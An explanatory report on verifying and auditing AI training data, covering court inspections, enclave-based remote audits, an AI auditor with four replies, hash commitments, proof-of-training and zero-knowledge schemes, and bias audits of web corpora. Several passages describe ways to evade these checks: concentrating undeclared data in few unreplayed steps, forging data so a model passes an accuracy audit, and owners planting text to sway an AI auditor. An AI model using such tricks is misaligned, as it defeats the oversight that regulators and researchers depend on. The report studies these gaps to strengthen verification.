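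The publishers in New York had several hundred terabytes to search. By the start of November 2024, their lawyers and experts had spent the equivalent of 27 days on it and had found millions of the publishers' articles, but were "nowhere near done". According to Tobitt (2024), in *‘Millions’ of NYT and NY Daily News stories taken by OpenAI*, the publishers complained of severe technical faults. OpenAI said that it had built them a powerful machine and installed hundreds of software tools at their request, and that their consultants had overwhelmed the file system with badly formed searches.

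On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (software-simulated computers) the company had provided. Austin (2024) relays reports that this was an accident and that the publishers had put in more than 150 hours since the start of the month. *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024) reports that OpenAI disputed the loss, and that the two sides argued over whether the evidence was gone or only in a different format, in which case the publishers could run their searches again.

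The underlying disagreement was about who should search the data. The publishers wanted OpenAI to admit which of almost 20 million pieces of content it had used for each model, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million separate requests. At a hearing in September 2024, the company had said that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently, and the judge ordered the inspection. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that one of its employees had admitted under oath in April that the company could run such searches and already had (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

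Outsiders cannot judge the accusation because the public copy of the testimony is largely blacked out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the case generally, and as of September the court had not ruled on the publishers' request for penalties. If the publishers are right, it took two years of inspections to answer a membership query that OpenAI could have answered at the outset.

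### How the protocols changed

Later defendants agreed to more useful equipment. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) put standard Python tools for data analysis on the inspection computer and required the company to install other search tools on reasonable request. The authors could use a script to select passages to print, and the two sides could agree to move portions of the data off site. Sterne Kessler reports that record companies suing the music generator Udio could use Audible Magic, a program that identifies recordings. The firm also suggests that a developer generate a fingerprint of every work in the corpus and let plaintiffs compare their own works with the list. No one would have to travel to inspect the data, but this method would find only exact copies.

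### What the inspectors learned, and who else did

The inspections were good at finding particular works. By September 2026 the publishers had listed 10.8 million articles, and OpenAI said the publishers' own experts believed it had trained on 6.3 million of them. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News sought judgment only on articles for which 80% of the three-word sequences appeared in OpenAI's copy and the two texts also shared a run of 16 words. The rules for detecting leaked test questions are similar, and an inspector with 500 test questions could have used the same software.

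Inspectors could not see what a developer had deleted or never put on the machine. Law360 reports that in February 2026, in a dispute over training datasets OpenAI had deleted, a judge let the company keep its in-house lawyers' messages about them private. In a case against Meta, the court let authors have the refined datasets but not the raw data behind them, because the raw data was much larger. That limit was reasonable in a dispute about which books Meta used, but it would have prevented an audit of how Meta filtered the data.

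Very little of this reached the public. The inspectors had signed non-disclosure agreements and could use what they found only for the lawsuit. When they cited it in a brief, the court received the full text under seal and the public got a redacted version. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) links to such a pair of filings from October. A trial might have made more public, but Anthropic settled with the book authors for $1.5 billion. In early November the New York publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide much of their case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

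Most of the details that became public were ones that one side needed for its argument. The publishers named several sources, including Common Crawl and an archive of 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI had obtained under a licence for non-commercial research. Nobody had a reason to publish how much of the training data was in each language.

### Sending code instead of people

Inspectors in a locked room read the data and promise not to disclose it. A researcher who only needs a count could instead send a program to run on the data and never see a document. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has built tools for this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials.

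The first was with Dailymotion, a French video site, in 2023. It was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. The researchers tested whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. The company uploaded a table to a secure server that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. It gave the researchers mock data so that they could write and test their code. They submitted the code with an explanation, and Dailymotion reviewed both before letting the code run. From the result they received, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

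Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides avoided the long legal review that usually comes first. But the finding was comfortable for Dailymotion, so the trial does not show how a company would treat a question whose answer might embarrass it.

The second trial rehearsed a test in which the UK's AI Safety Institute would evaluate an Anthropic model without showing the company its questions, and Anthropic would keep the model's weights from the institute. OpenMined put the model and the questions into a hardware enclave, the kind of protected processor area that Rajore and colleagues used to score models on secret tests. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. The two sides used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so the trial tested the procedure but not its security against anyone with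 a motive to break it. Beers and Toner say that running the largest models this way will take significant engineering but no further basic research.

The researcher in the running example could use both designs. To count the dialect documents before and after filtering, she would write a program using a few thousand invented documents that the developer sent her in the corpus's format, and get back two numbers. For the 500 questions she would need the enclave, where a program could compare them with the corpus by meaning without letting either side read the other's text.

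In OpenMined's projects so far, however, the owner could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. They cite a proposed American law that would require social media companies to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation has vetted.

### How an enclave proves which program it runs

The researcher would be sending her questions to a computer that belongs to the developer. Before she does, she needs to know that the computer is running the search program they agreed on and not one that saves a copy. The enclave can prove this to her through a procedure called remote attestation:

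1. The two sides publish the program's source code, and she computes a hash of the finished program.
2. The developer loads the program into the enclave, and the processor computes a hash of the memory from which it starts.
3. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private one inside the enclave.
4. The processor puts the hash and the program's public key into a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
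5. She checks the signature and compares the hash with her own. If they match, she opens an encrypted connection to the holder of the private key and sends her questions.

If the developer changes one line of the program, the hash changes and she stops at the last step. The developer can use the same report to confirm that the program will return only what they agreed.

The proof identifies the program but doesn't show that it works correctly, so somebody still has to check the source code for mistakes. It also can't show that the files the developer feeds in are the ones it trained on, which needs a different kind of proof. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring how long operations take or how much power they use.

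### An AI auditor with four possible replies

Judging whether a corpus portrays a group fairly requires reading the passages, which a counting program cannot do, and a human reader would remember them afterwards. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads private files inside an enclave, answers questions about them and keeps no memory of the session.

The data owner first computes a hash of every file and gives the auditor, an AI agent, a signed list of the hashes. An outside questioner, another AI agent, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time. To answer, the auditor can list, search and read the owner's files, and it aborts the session if a file no longer matches its hash. It may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. Every request and file goes into a running fingerprint of the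 session, which both the auditor and the owner sign. The owner also receives the auditor's full reasoning in encrypted form, which the questioner cannot read without the owner's help.

The owner limits the number of questions, typically to 40, and this caps how much can leak. If K is the number of questions and A is the set of possible replies, the information I that the questioner gains is at most

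$$I\le K\log_2|A|=40\times\log_2 4=40\times 2=80\text{ bits}$$

Each reply picks out one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits. Eighty bits is ten bytes, about enough to store a ten-letter word. Nobody could copy a chapter or a 256-bit encryption key out of a corpus this way in one session.

The bound limits the amount of information regardless of its value, and some valuable secrets are short. A ten-digit phone number holds about 33 bits, so 34 yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range would reveal Anna's. Seven such questions would give a rival the share of code in the corpus to within one percentage point. The bound also applies per session, so ten sessions could leak 800 bits. Rowstron suggests that the owner could approve each question before the auditor answers it. This would stop the question about Anna but also give the developer back the veto that troubled Beers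 and Toner.

### The test on 21 papers

Rowstron tried the design on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The questioner had each paper and tried to establish five things, including whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether it had produced the results. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. Seven needed more than 40 questions in total, and the longest needed 54, or 108 bits.

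The verdict on the first point was "yes" for 18 papers, "partial" for two and "no" for one. When Rowstron gave the questioner a paper chosen at random from the other 20, the system returned "no" to both factual questions every time. It was less consistent on matters of judgement, such as whether the code was complete and of good quality, and a bias audit consists largely of such judgements. Of the 63 answers on these matters, 18 changed when the questioner had the wrong paper, although the code was the same.

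As a further check, Rowstron gave another AI tool full access to the code. Its answers differed from 11 of the 105 verdicts, none of them on the two factual questions. In one case, the auditor had called the code complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty shells. Both ran on the same family of Google models, so their agreement on the other verdicts is weaker support than it looks.

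The trial did not test whether the design keeps data private. Rowstron's processor had no suitable enclave, so he emulated one. The auditor relied on a Google model outside the enclave, so Google received the files the auditor read. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave but would reason less well. Rowstron expects that providers will soon offer their best models on processors with built-in enclaves.

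An owner could also plant text in its files to sway the auditor. Rowstron argues that owners would be deterred because the text would remain in a signed record that a court could examine. That should work for a company's own code, but less well for a web corpus, where a developer could plausibly say that the text came from somebody's website.

The size of the corpus is a further problem. With 50 file requests per question, an auditor could make 2,000 requests in a session, but the example corpus has four billion documents. The auditor would have to rely on the search tool to find the right ones, and in Rowstron's design the owner runs that tool. It would be better to run an agreed counting program over the whole corpus inside the enclave and use the AI auditor only for passages that need interpretation.

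### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Court inspection is the most independent of these arrangements because plaintiffs choose their own experts, subject to the protective order. It is also the most expensive. The Times had spent at least $7.6 million on its whole case by November 2024, and it wants OpenAI to pay for the inspections. Few authors could afford this alone, and a researcher with a question about a dialect has no grounds to sue.

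The remote designs are much cheaper but leave more decisions to the developer. In the Dailymotion trial, the company approved the topic and the code. In Rowstron's prototype, the company under audit sets the number of questions, chooses the outside model the auditor uses, and provides the account for it.

A public body could take over these choices. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends that national authorities accredit outside evaluators, who would get controlled access to model internals and the lineage of training data. A regulator could assign an accredited auditor to each developer and recover the cost through a fee, so the developer would still pay for the audit but would not choose the auditor. The regulator would still need the power to require answers to questions the developer would rather refuse.

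### Checking a sample of billions

Nobody can read four billion documents, but the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. The courts have already settled on a sample size for a similar problem, searching ChatGPT's conversation logs. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the New York cases, a protocol called for two samples of five million rows each, using a formula from a lawsuit against Anthropic.

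In the running example, a random sample of five million of the six billion documents the developer collected would include about 1,670 in the dialect. If the filter removed 75% of those, the estimated removal rate would be accurate to about two percentage points, which is more than enough to show that the filter treats the dialect differently. Reading the sample at a minute per document would take one person about 40 years, so software would have to pick out the dialect documents. People could then check a few hundred of its decisions.

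Sampling is much less effective for rare material. If an auditor reads 10,000 random documents from the finished corpus and finds no instructions for making weapons, she can be 95% confident that documents with such instructions make up less than 0.03% of it. The corpus could still contain about 1.2 million of them.

The result also depends on who draws the sample. The publishers allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the chat logs they had requested, skewing the set of 20 million that it eventually produced. If a corpus were in an enclave, the agreed program could draw the sample, starting from a random number that both sides help generate, so that neither could control which documents are chosen.

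## Proving that a disclosure is true

An enclave can prove which program searched the corpus, but the program searches whatever files the developer loads. A developer that trained on the 500 test questions could delete them from a copy of the corpus, open the copy to inspectors and write an accurate datasheet for it, and no search would find the questions. To rule this out, an outsider needs proof that the released weights were trained on exactly the files she can check. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory already attest to the data mixtures they used, but typically made general claims that nobody could verify.

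### Fixing the corpus with a hash tree

A developer can start by publishing a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a dataset at a given time without revealing it, so that the developer can't change the dataset unnoticed. The commitment is usually the root of a hash tree. To compute it, the developer hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left.

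In a simplified example, a corpus has four documents, and each hashes to a two-digit number, though real hashes are usually 256 bits long. The developer combines two numbers by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

| Level | Values | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A = 12, B = 47, C = 30, D = 81 | One hash per document |
| Pairs | AB = 65, CD = 57 | 3×12 + 7×47 = 365; 3×30 + 7×81 = 657 |
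| Root | 94 | 3×65 + 7×57 = 594 |

The developer publishes only the root, 94, and the date. A year later an inspector asks for document C. The developer gives her the document and two other numbers, 81 and 65. She hashes C to get 30, combines it with 81 to get 57, and combines 65 with 57 to get 94. If the developer had altered C so that it hashed to 31, the inspector would have ended up with 15 instead of 94. With this toy rule, anyone could find another document that passes the check, but nobody knows how to do that with a real hash function.

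The example corpus of four billion documents needs a tree of 32 levels, so the proof for one document is 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. One processor core hashing 500 megabytes a second could hash the whole corpus in about 13 hours. The developer should mix a random string into each document before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could hash a famous novel and look for the result among the hashes they receive.

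The inspector now knows that C was in the committed set and that nobody has changed it since. She can also draw a random sample by picking positions in the tree. But she cannot tell whether C was used to train the model, whether any document is missing from the tree, or whether the web address recorded for C is genuine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a similar limit for programs that fetch data. Cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

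The date of publication also matters, because a root published after training could belong to a cleaned copy of the dataset. Even a root published before training does not stop a developer from committing to one dataset and training on another.

### Proving use and proving completeness

Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that the disclosed data was used and checking that it was all the data used. A novelist who suspects a developer of copying her book needs only proof of use. The researcher with the 500 questions needs proof of completeness, because even if she gets a "no" for each question, the developer may have trained on them in files she never searched.

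Completeness is harder to prove because a verifier would have to test for data she doesn't know exists. She can instead check whether the declared data, in the declared order, fully accounts for the change from the starting weights to the final ones. If it does, no other data was used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains on its own scraped data before training on the trust's data. To guard against this, the trust would ask for the checkpoints saved during training and repeat the training between them. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run.

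None of this covers documents that the developer's filter removed, since those documents never affected the weights. To answer her question about the dialect, the researcher would need a second commitment to the six billion documents the developer collected, and evidence that the developer ran the filter it described.

### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for checks that take less computation than repeating the whole training run. They define a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the data in the order it was used, the training code and the checkpoints, and the verifier runs three kinds of test.

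One test requires the developer to hash all its documents together to get a random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single comma gives a different seed and a completely different order. A developer therefore cannot take finished weights and work backwards to an unobjectionable dataset that would have produced them.

Another test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen in training than on comparable text it hasn't seen. The verifier takes 1% of the documents and checks that the model's advantage on each one jumps at the right checkpoint. This exposes invented checkpoints, as well as documents that the developer claimed to use but skipped. It misses documents the developer used without disclosing them, because the verifier doesn't know which ones to try.

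To check a disclosure, a verifier can retrain the model between two checkpoints and compare the result with the developer's. Choi and colleagues tried this on a model with 124 million weights. When they secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of the training data, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed that the declared data could not explain the change.

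The first two tests take 1.3% of the original computing, and retraining takes more on top of that. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments. Each segment held about 490 million tokens, while the researcher's 500 questions, at 70 tokens each, come to 35,000 tokens, or 0.007% of a segment. The method also requires a verifier whom the developer trusts with its data, code and weights, and it does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

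### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a developer has published the number 2, the remainder from dividing 3⁷ by 23, and wants to prove that it knows the exponent without revealing the 7. It picks a random number, 6, and sends an auditor the remainder of 3⁶, which is 16. The auditor replies with a random challenge, 3. The developer multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number, which makes 27. It sends 5, because 3¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 and it can therefore drop multiples of 11. The auditor checks that

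$$3^{5}\equiv 16\times 2^{3}\equiv 13 \pmod{23}$$

The random 6 hides the 7, so she learns nothing about it. A developer that didn't know the exponent could prepare a correct reply to only one of the 11 possible challenges. With numbers of realistic size, it would have almost no chance of replying correctly.

To prove a training step, the developer has to do something similar for all the arithmetic that turned one set of weights into the next. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning, which takes under a second per step for a network with ten million weights, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). Other systems are much slower. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Even at zkDL's speed, one step of a model with 400 billion weights would take about 11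 hours to prove if the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights.

Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove if the developer adjusts only a small add-on to a fixed model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof takes about 17 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take nearly two days. A laptop can check the final proof of the whole run in a fifth of a second. For full-scale training, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate that proving would multiply the cost by about 500,000. A $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove. These proofs also usually don't hide the training procedure, because the checking program contains it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure is often a trade secret.

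Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving something about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For the operations they measured, this took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The researcher could have a developer prove how well its secret model predicts her questions. A very good score would suggest that the model had been trained on them, but the method has the same uncertainty as membership inference and doesn't prove which data the developer used.

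### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma published their design in September 2026. They do not prove every step. Instead, a sealed program runs beside the training code on the developer's own machines and produces a certificate, a long chain of signed records. For each training step it does the following:

1. It takes fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data, and the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps from step to step.
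2. After the step, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It computes a random number from the records so far. With a small probability p, it replays the step with the declared data and program and compares the results.
4. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it then discards.

The program records the result of each step before it determines whether to replay that step, so a developer cannot cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked.

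Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program first compresses them. It multiplies each row of weights by a few columns of fixed random numbers and hashes only the resulting sums. For example, if a row has the weights 2, 5 and 1 and a column has the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the sum is 2×3 + 5×4 + 1×5 = 31. If someone raises the first weight to 3, the sum becomes 34. To keep it at 31, they must also alter another weight, for example by lowering the 5 to 4.25. In general, hiding a change requires altering at least one more weight in the row than there are columns.

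A verifier who receives the certificate checks that each step begins where the last one ended, that the run started from the weights the developer gave her, and that the released model matches a fingerprint in the chain. She can then look up text, because the records contain a hash of every overlapping window of tokens in the data. Liu and Sharma's public website combines these hashes into a Bloom filter. As with Marone and Van Durme's filter, she can find exact copies of her questions but not paraphrases. Unlike their filter, which stores separate blocks, public hashes of overlapping windows would let someone who knows part of a document recover the rest token by token.

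Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest test, on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. By replaying 1% of training steps, they detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty whenever the amount was large enough to matter. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but could not change its behaviour much without damaging the model.

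The guarantees depend mainly on the developer being unable to tamper with the sealed program, even though it runs on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code, which they call an engineering trade-off. In a small security test, the AI agent Kimi K3 failed to forge a certificate in eight hours. That is reassuring, but the test was far weaker than a professional attack. Liu and Sharma also assume that the verifier can inspect the starting weights for hidden training, and that the training program is too small to contain data of its own.

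The verifier can check the whole declaration if the developer shares both the data and the weights, but with only the weights she can check just that a particular test was not in the training data. Liu and Sharma offer neither check for models that people can use only through a company's servers, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### The odds of catching a false step

If the program replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

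$$1-(1-p)^{k}$$

| False steps | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 16 | 15% | 81% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A developer that slipped one of the 500 questions into each of 500 steps would almost certainly be caught. But a batch of half a million tokens, the size Choi and colleagues used, can hold all 500 questions 14 times over, so one false step would be enough, and it would escape detection 99% of the time. A single exposure might teach the model little, but even 16 false steps, one for each time Yang and colleagues trained on their paraphrased questions, would escape 85% of the time. Liu and Sharma's near-certain results come from tests that spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which a cheat would not do. Raising p to 10% would help considerably, but it would mean repeating a tenth of the training.

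The formal guarantee is weaker than the results in the table. A replay compares the fingerprints and one randomly chosen weight, so it could miss a change designed to leave the fingerprint intact. If such a change altered 1,000 of two billion weights, a replay would have a one-in-two-million chance of catching it. The reason to trust replays despite this is that nobody found a useful change of this kind in the experiments.

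A developer exposed by a replay could also abandon the run and start again. Liu and Sharma therefore issue a single-use number for each run and count an abandoned run as a failure.

### Honest training on forged data

Even a flawless proof of training can mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a secret model is accurate, fair or private. In a hypothetical example, an insurer wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit, and it knows the audit cases in advance. The insurer puts those cases in its training data with the right answers, surrounds each with nearly identical cases marked "deny", and trains a model honestly on the result. The model gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else.

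In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same population. Similar forgeries made an unfair model look fair, and standard statistical tests of the training data did not detect them. A provider can defeat a privacy guarantee without knowing the audit data by copying a person's record many times, because the guarantee assumes each person appears once. Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Most of their experiments used decision trees on small tables of data, with only preliminary results for neural networks, so they show the flaw in the schemes more clearly than how easily someone could exploit it in a large language model.

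The insurer's trick is a form of contamination that still yields a valid certificate. To prevent it, Luck and colleagues have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases, and the provider then proves its score on those cases. With 10,000 fresh cases, a model that passes will almost never have a true error rate more than four percentage points above the limit. An auditor of training data should follow the same order, deciding which documents to sample and which dialects to count only after the developer has published its root. Each set of test cases can be used only once, because the provider learns them.

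### What a frontier developer could prove now

A leading developer could now commit to its corpus with negligible computation and open random documents to an inspector. It could also let a trusted verifier retrain a few segments on its own machines, as Choi and colleagues propose. Training Witnesses has been tested on models with up to 2 billion weights, while Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion and was trained on 16,384 GPUs. Liu and Sharma found that the computation required grew roughly in line with model size, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the method works across thousands of machines.

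Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set out a plan for models of that size in June 2026. The developer would publish a single hash covering the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while devices controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between computers. The auditor would then pick random moments of the run, and the developer would prove in zero knowledge that it had followed the plan. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away.

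These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Leaving out reinforcement learning is the more serious gap for contamination, because outsiders found the leaked ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's post-training data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more cautiously recommends replaying random samples of committed records on isolated machines for now and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

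### Oaths, logs and whistleblowers

Until then, outsiders depend mostly on people. A sworn statement costs almost nothing and can cover what cryptography leaves out, including discarded documents, post-training and the reasons for a filter. The signer risks prosecution for lying, but can still be mistaken. Ai2's staff, for example, could have sworn in good faith that they had removed ZebraLogic. Requiring developers to keep records helps with such mistakes because somebody can search the records later, provided the developer cannot rewrite them first.

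Whistleblowers are the best source on whether a disclosure is complete, since an employee may know about a second dataset that outsiders wouldn't think to look for, but they are unpredictable. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to rely heavily on complaints from workers, data suppliers and consumers, because agencies have few AI experts. Food labels are a discouraging precedent. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped checking random samples. The agency could already measure the vitamins, so better proofs would not have solved its problem.

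A commitment makes each of these safeguards stronger. Suppose the law required a developer to publish a root before training, update the root whenever it added data, and have a named executive swear that the tree contained all the training data. An employee who knew of a hidden file could give the regulator a copy. The regulator would ask the developer for the short list of hashes that connects the file to the root, and a developer that had left the file out could not produce that list. The employee would still have to show that the developer trained on the file, but the regulator would know which logs to demand and which executive to question about the oath.

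## What a bias audit needs from the data

Even a disclosure that a developer can prove is true may be of little use to someone looking for bias. The corpus, the model or both can be biased. A model is biased if it works worse for some groups than for others, or if its answers consistently favour some groups over others. An auditor can test a model for bias without seeing its training data, but usually needs the data to find out where the bias came from.

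Dodge and colleagues looked for the same bias in a model and its training data. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that descends from one trained on the web corpus C4, with 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnicities. One asked whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" was among those the model favoured most and "Arab" among those it favoured least. C4 showed a similar pattern, with positive words making up 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" and 65.7% in those that mention "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the text caused the model's answers. To show that, someone would have to train a second model on an altered corpus.

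### What auditors found in open corpora

Google had published the list of "bad words" it used to filter C4, and a datasheet would have named the list too. That is enough to make an auditor suspect that the filter removed harmless pages, but Dodge and colleagues had to read the removed documents to find out how many were harmless. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

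Dodge and colleagues also looked up where 175,000 random C4 pages were hosted, which required only the pages' web addresses. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were 340 in India and three in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so the real gap is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Auditors could not have found the gap from a datasheet that listed only "Common Crawl, English".

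A datasheet can also be wrong, because developers rely on software to tell languages apart. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language corpora in five public collections. The volunteers marked whether each line was usable text in the right language. Fifteen corpora had no usable lines, and in 87 fewer than half were usable. Much of the "Shona" in a collection called mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. A developer who relied on those labels would have listed Shona and Hawaiian in the datasheet without knowing they were wrong.

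These findings depended on random samples from each language, because a random sample from the whole collection would have hidden them. More than 63% of mC4's sentences are in its eight largest languages, which are nearly all of good quality. When Kreutzer and colleagues weighted the languages by size, 93% of the mC4 sentences they had checked were correct, but the figure fell to 72% when they gave each language equal weight. Checking took little effort, since a native speaker could check 100 clean English sentences in under two minutes, and people who did not know a language could often spot the worst problems.

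Software also misidentifies dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, which Dodge and colleagues call African American English. The same classifier found the dialect in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama and 0.07% of those in C4. Three native speakers then read about 1,000 of the C4 texts it had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier rated 50 to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

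The readers also thought that half of the C4 texts that did contain such features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some looked machine-generated, and others were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect. If both results hold for C4 as a whole, only about one in five of the pages the classifier counts contains these features and seems to be by a native speaker. A table of dialect shares, which is more than datasheets normally offer, would have exaggerated how well the corpus represents these speakers. Showing this required access to the text and people able to judge it.

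The result also casts doubt on the removal rates that Dodge and colleagues reported for C4, because the rates describe pages that a program classified as African American English, perhaps wrongly. But the bias still seems to be real. Deas and colleagues used a second program that looks for grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be driving", and found that the word list had made all of these features rarer. Thirteen of the 16 newer filters they tested on web pages were also more likely to remove the dialect than the English of white Americans.

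Metadata can reveal problems that someone reading single pages might miss. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a filtered web corpus. The agent could count documents by website, date or language score without limit, but could read at most 300. In each of three runs, which cost under $3 each, it found the same machine-generated content farm on free hosting services. The farm supplies 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and at its peak made up 38.7% of a single crawl. A native speaker who did not know where the pages came from judged 74% of the farm's sampled pages defective, compared with 8% of a random sample.

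The agent could measure the farm exactly because FineWeb2's developers had published each page's address and crawl date. A datasheet listing the top 100 websites might have missed the farm, because it was spread over 2,851 addresses.

In some cases an auditor doesn't need the corpus. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four published filters on sentences from an ordinary Common Crawl release. Among the sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filtered sentences they judged. The researchers had picked many of those sentences because the filters and other safety systems disagreed on them, so the 88.5% figure does not describe filtered text in general. A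 datasheet naming a public filter and its cut-off score would have been enough for this audit.

### Whether a representative corpus makes a fair model

Shen and colleagues hold that a representative corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. If they are right, a group's rarity in the corpus does not establish that the model will treat the group badly. A developer can make up for that rarity by weighting the group's documents more heavily, and can build the weighting into the training algorithm, which no disclosure rule covers. The developer's other training choices also shape the model and can introduce a bias that the mix of documents would not predict.

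Giving a language more weight only helps if the dataset has enough text in that language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. To give Javanese 1% of the weight of English, a developer would have to repeat every Javanese document 45,000 times. The model would probably memorise the documents without learning the language.

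Kreutzer and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of good text matters most. They compared their audit with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data, for the 21 languages with results in both. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, 0.66 with the number of sentences, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is roughly the number of correct sentences. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) This fits the view that a language needs enough good text rather than a proportional share, though it doesn't prove cause.

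Experiments that alter a corpus are rarer and harder to interpret. Removing Reddit had mixed effects in the comparison by Yahia and colleagues. This shows that an auditor cannot infer a model's bias from its list of sources. It does not settle whether a representative corpus is necessary, because Reddit's users are unrepresentative.

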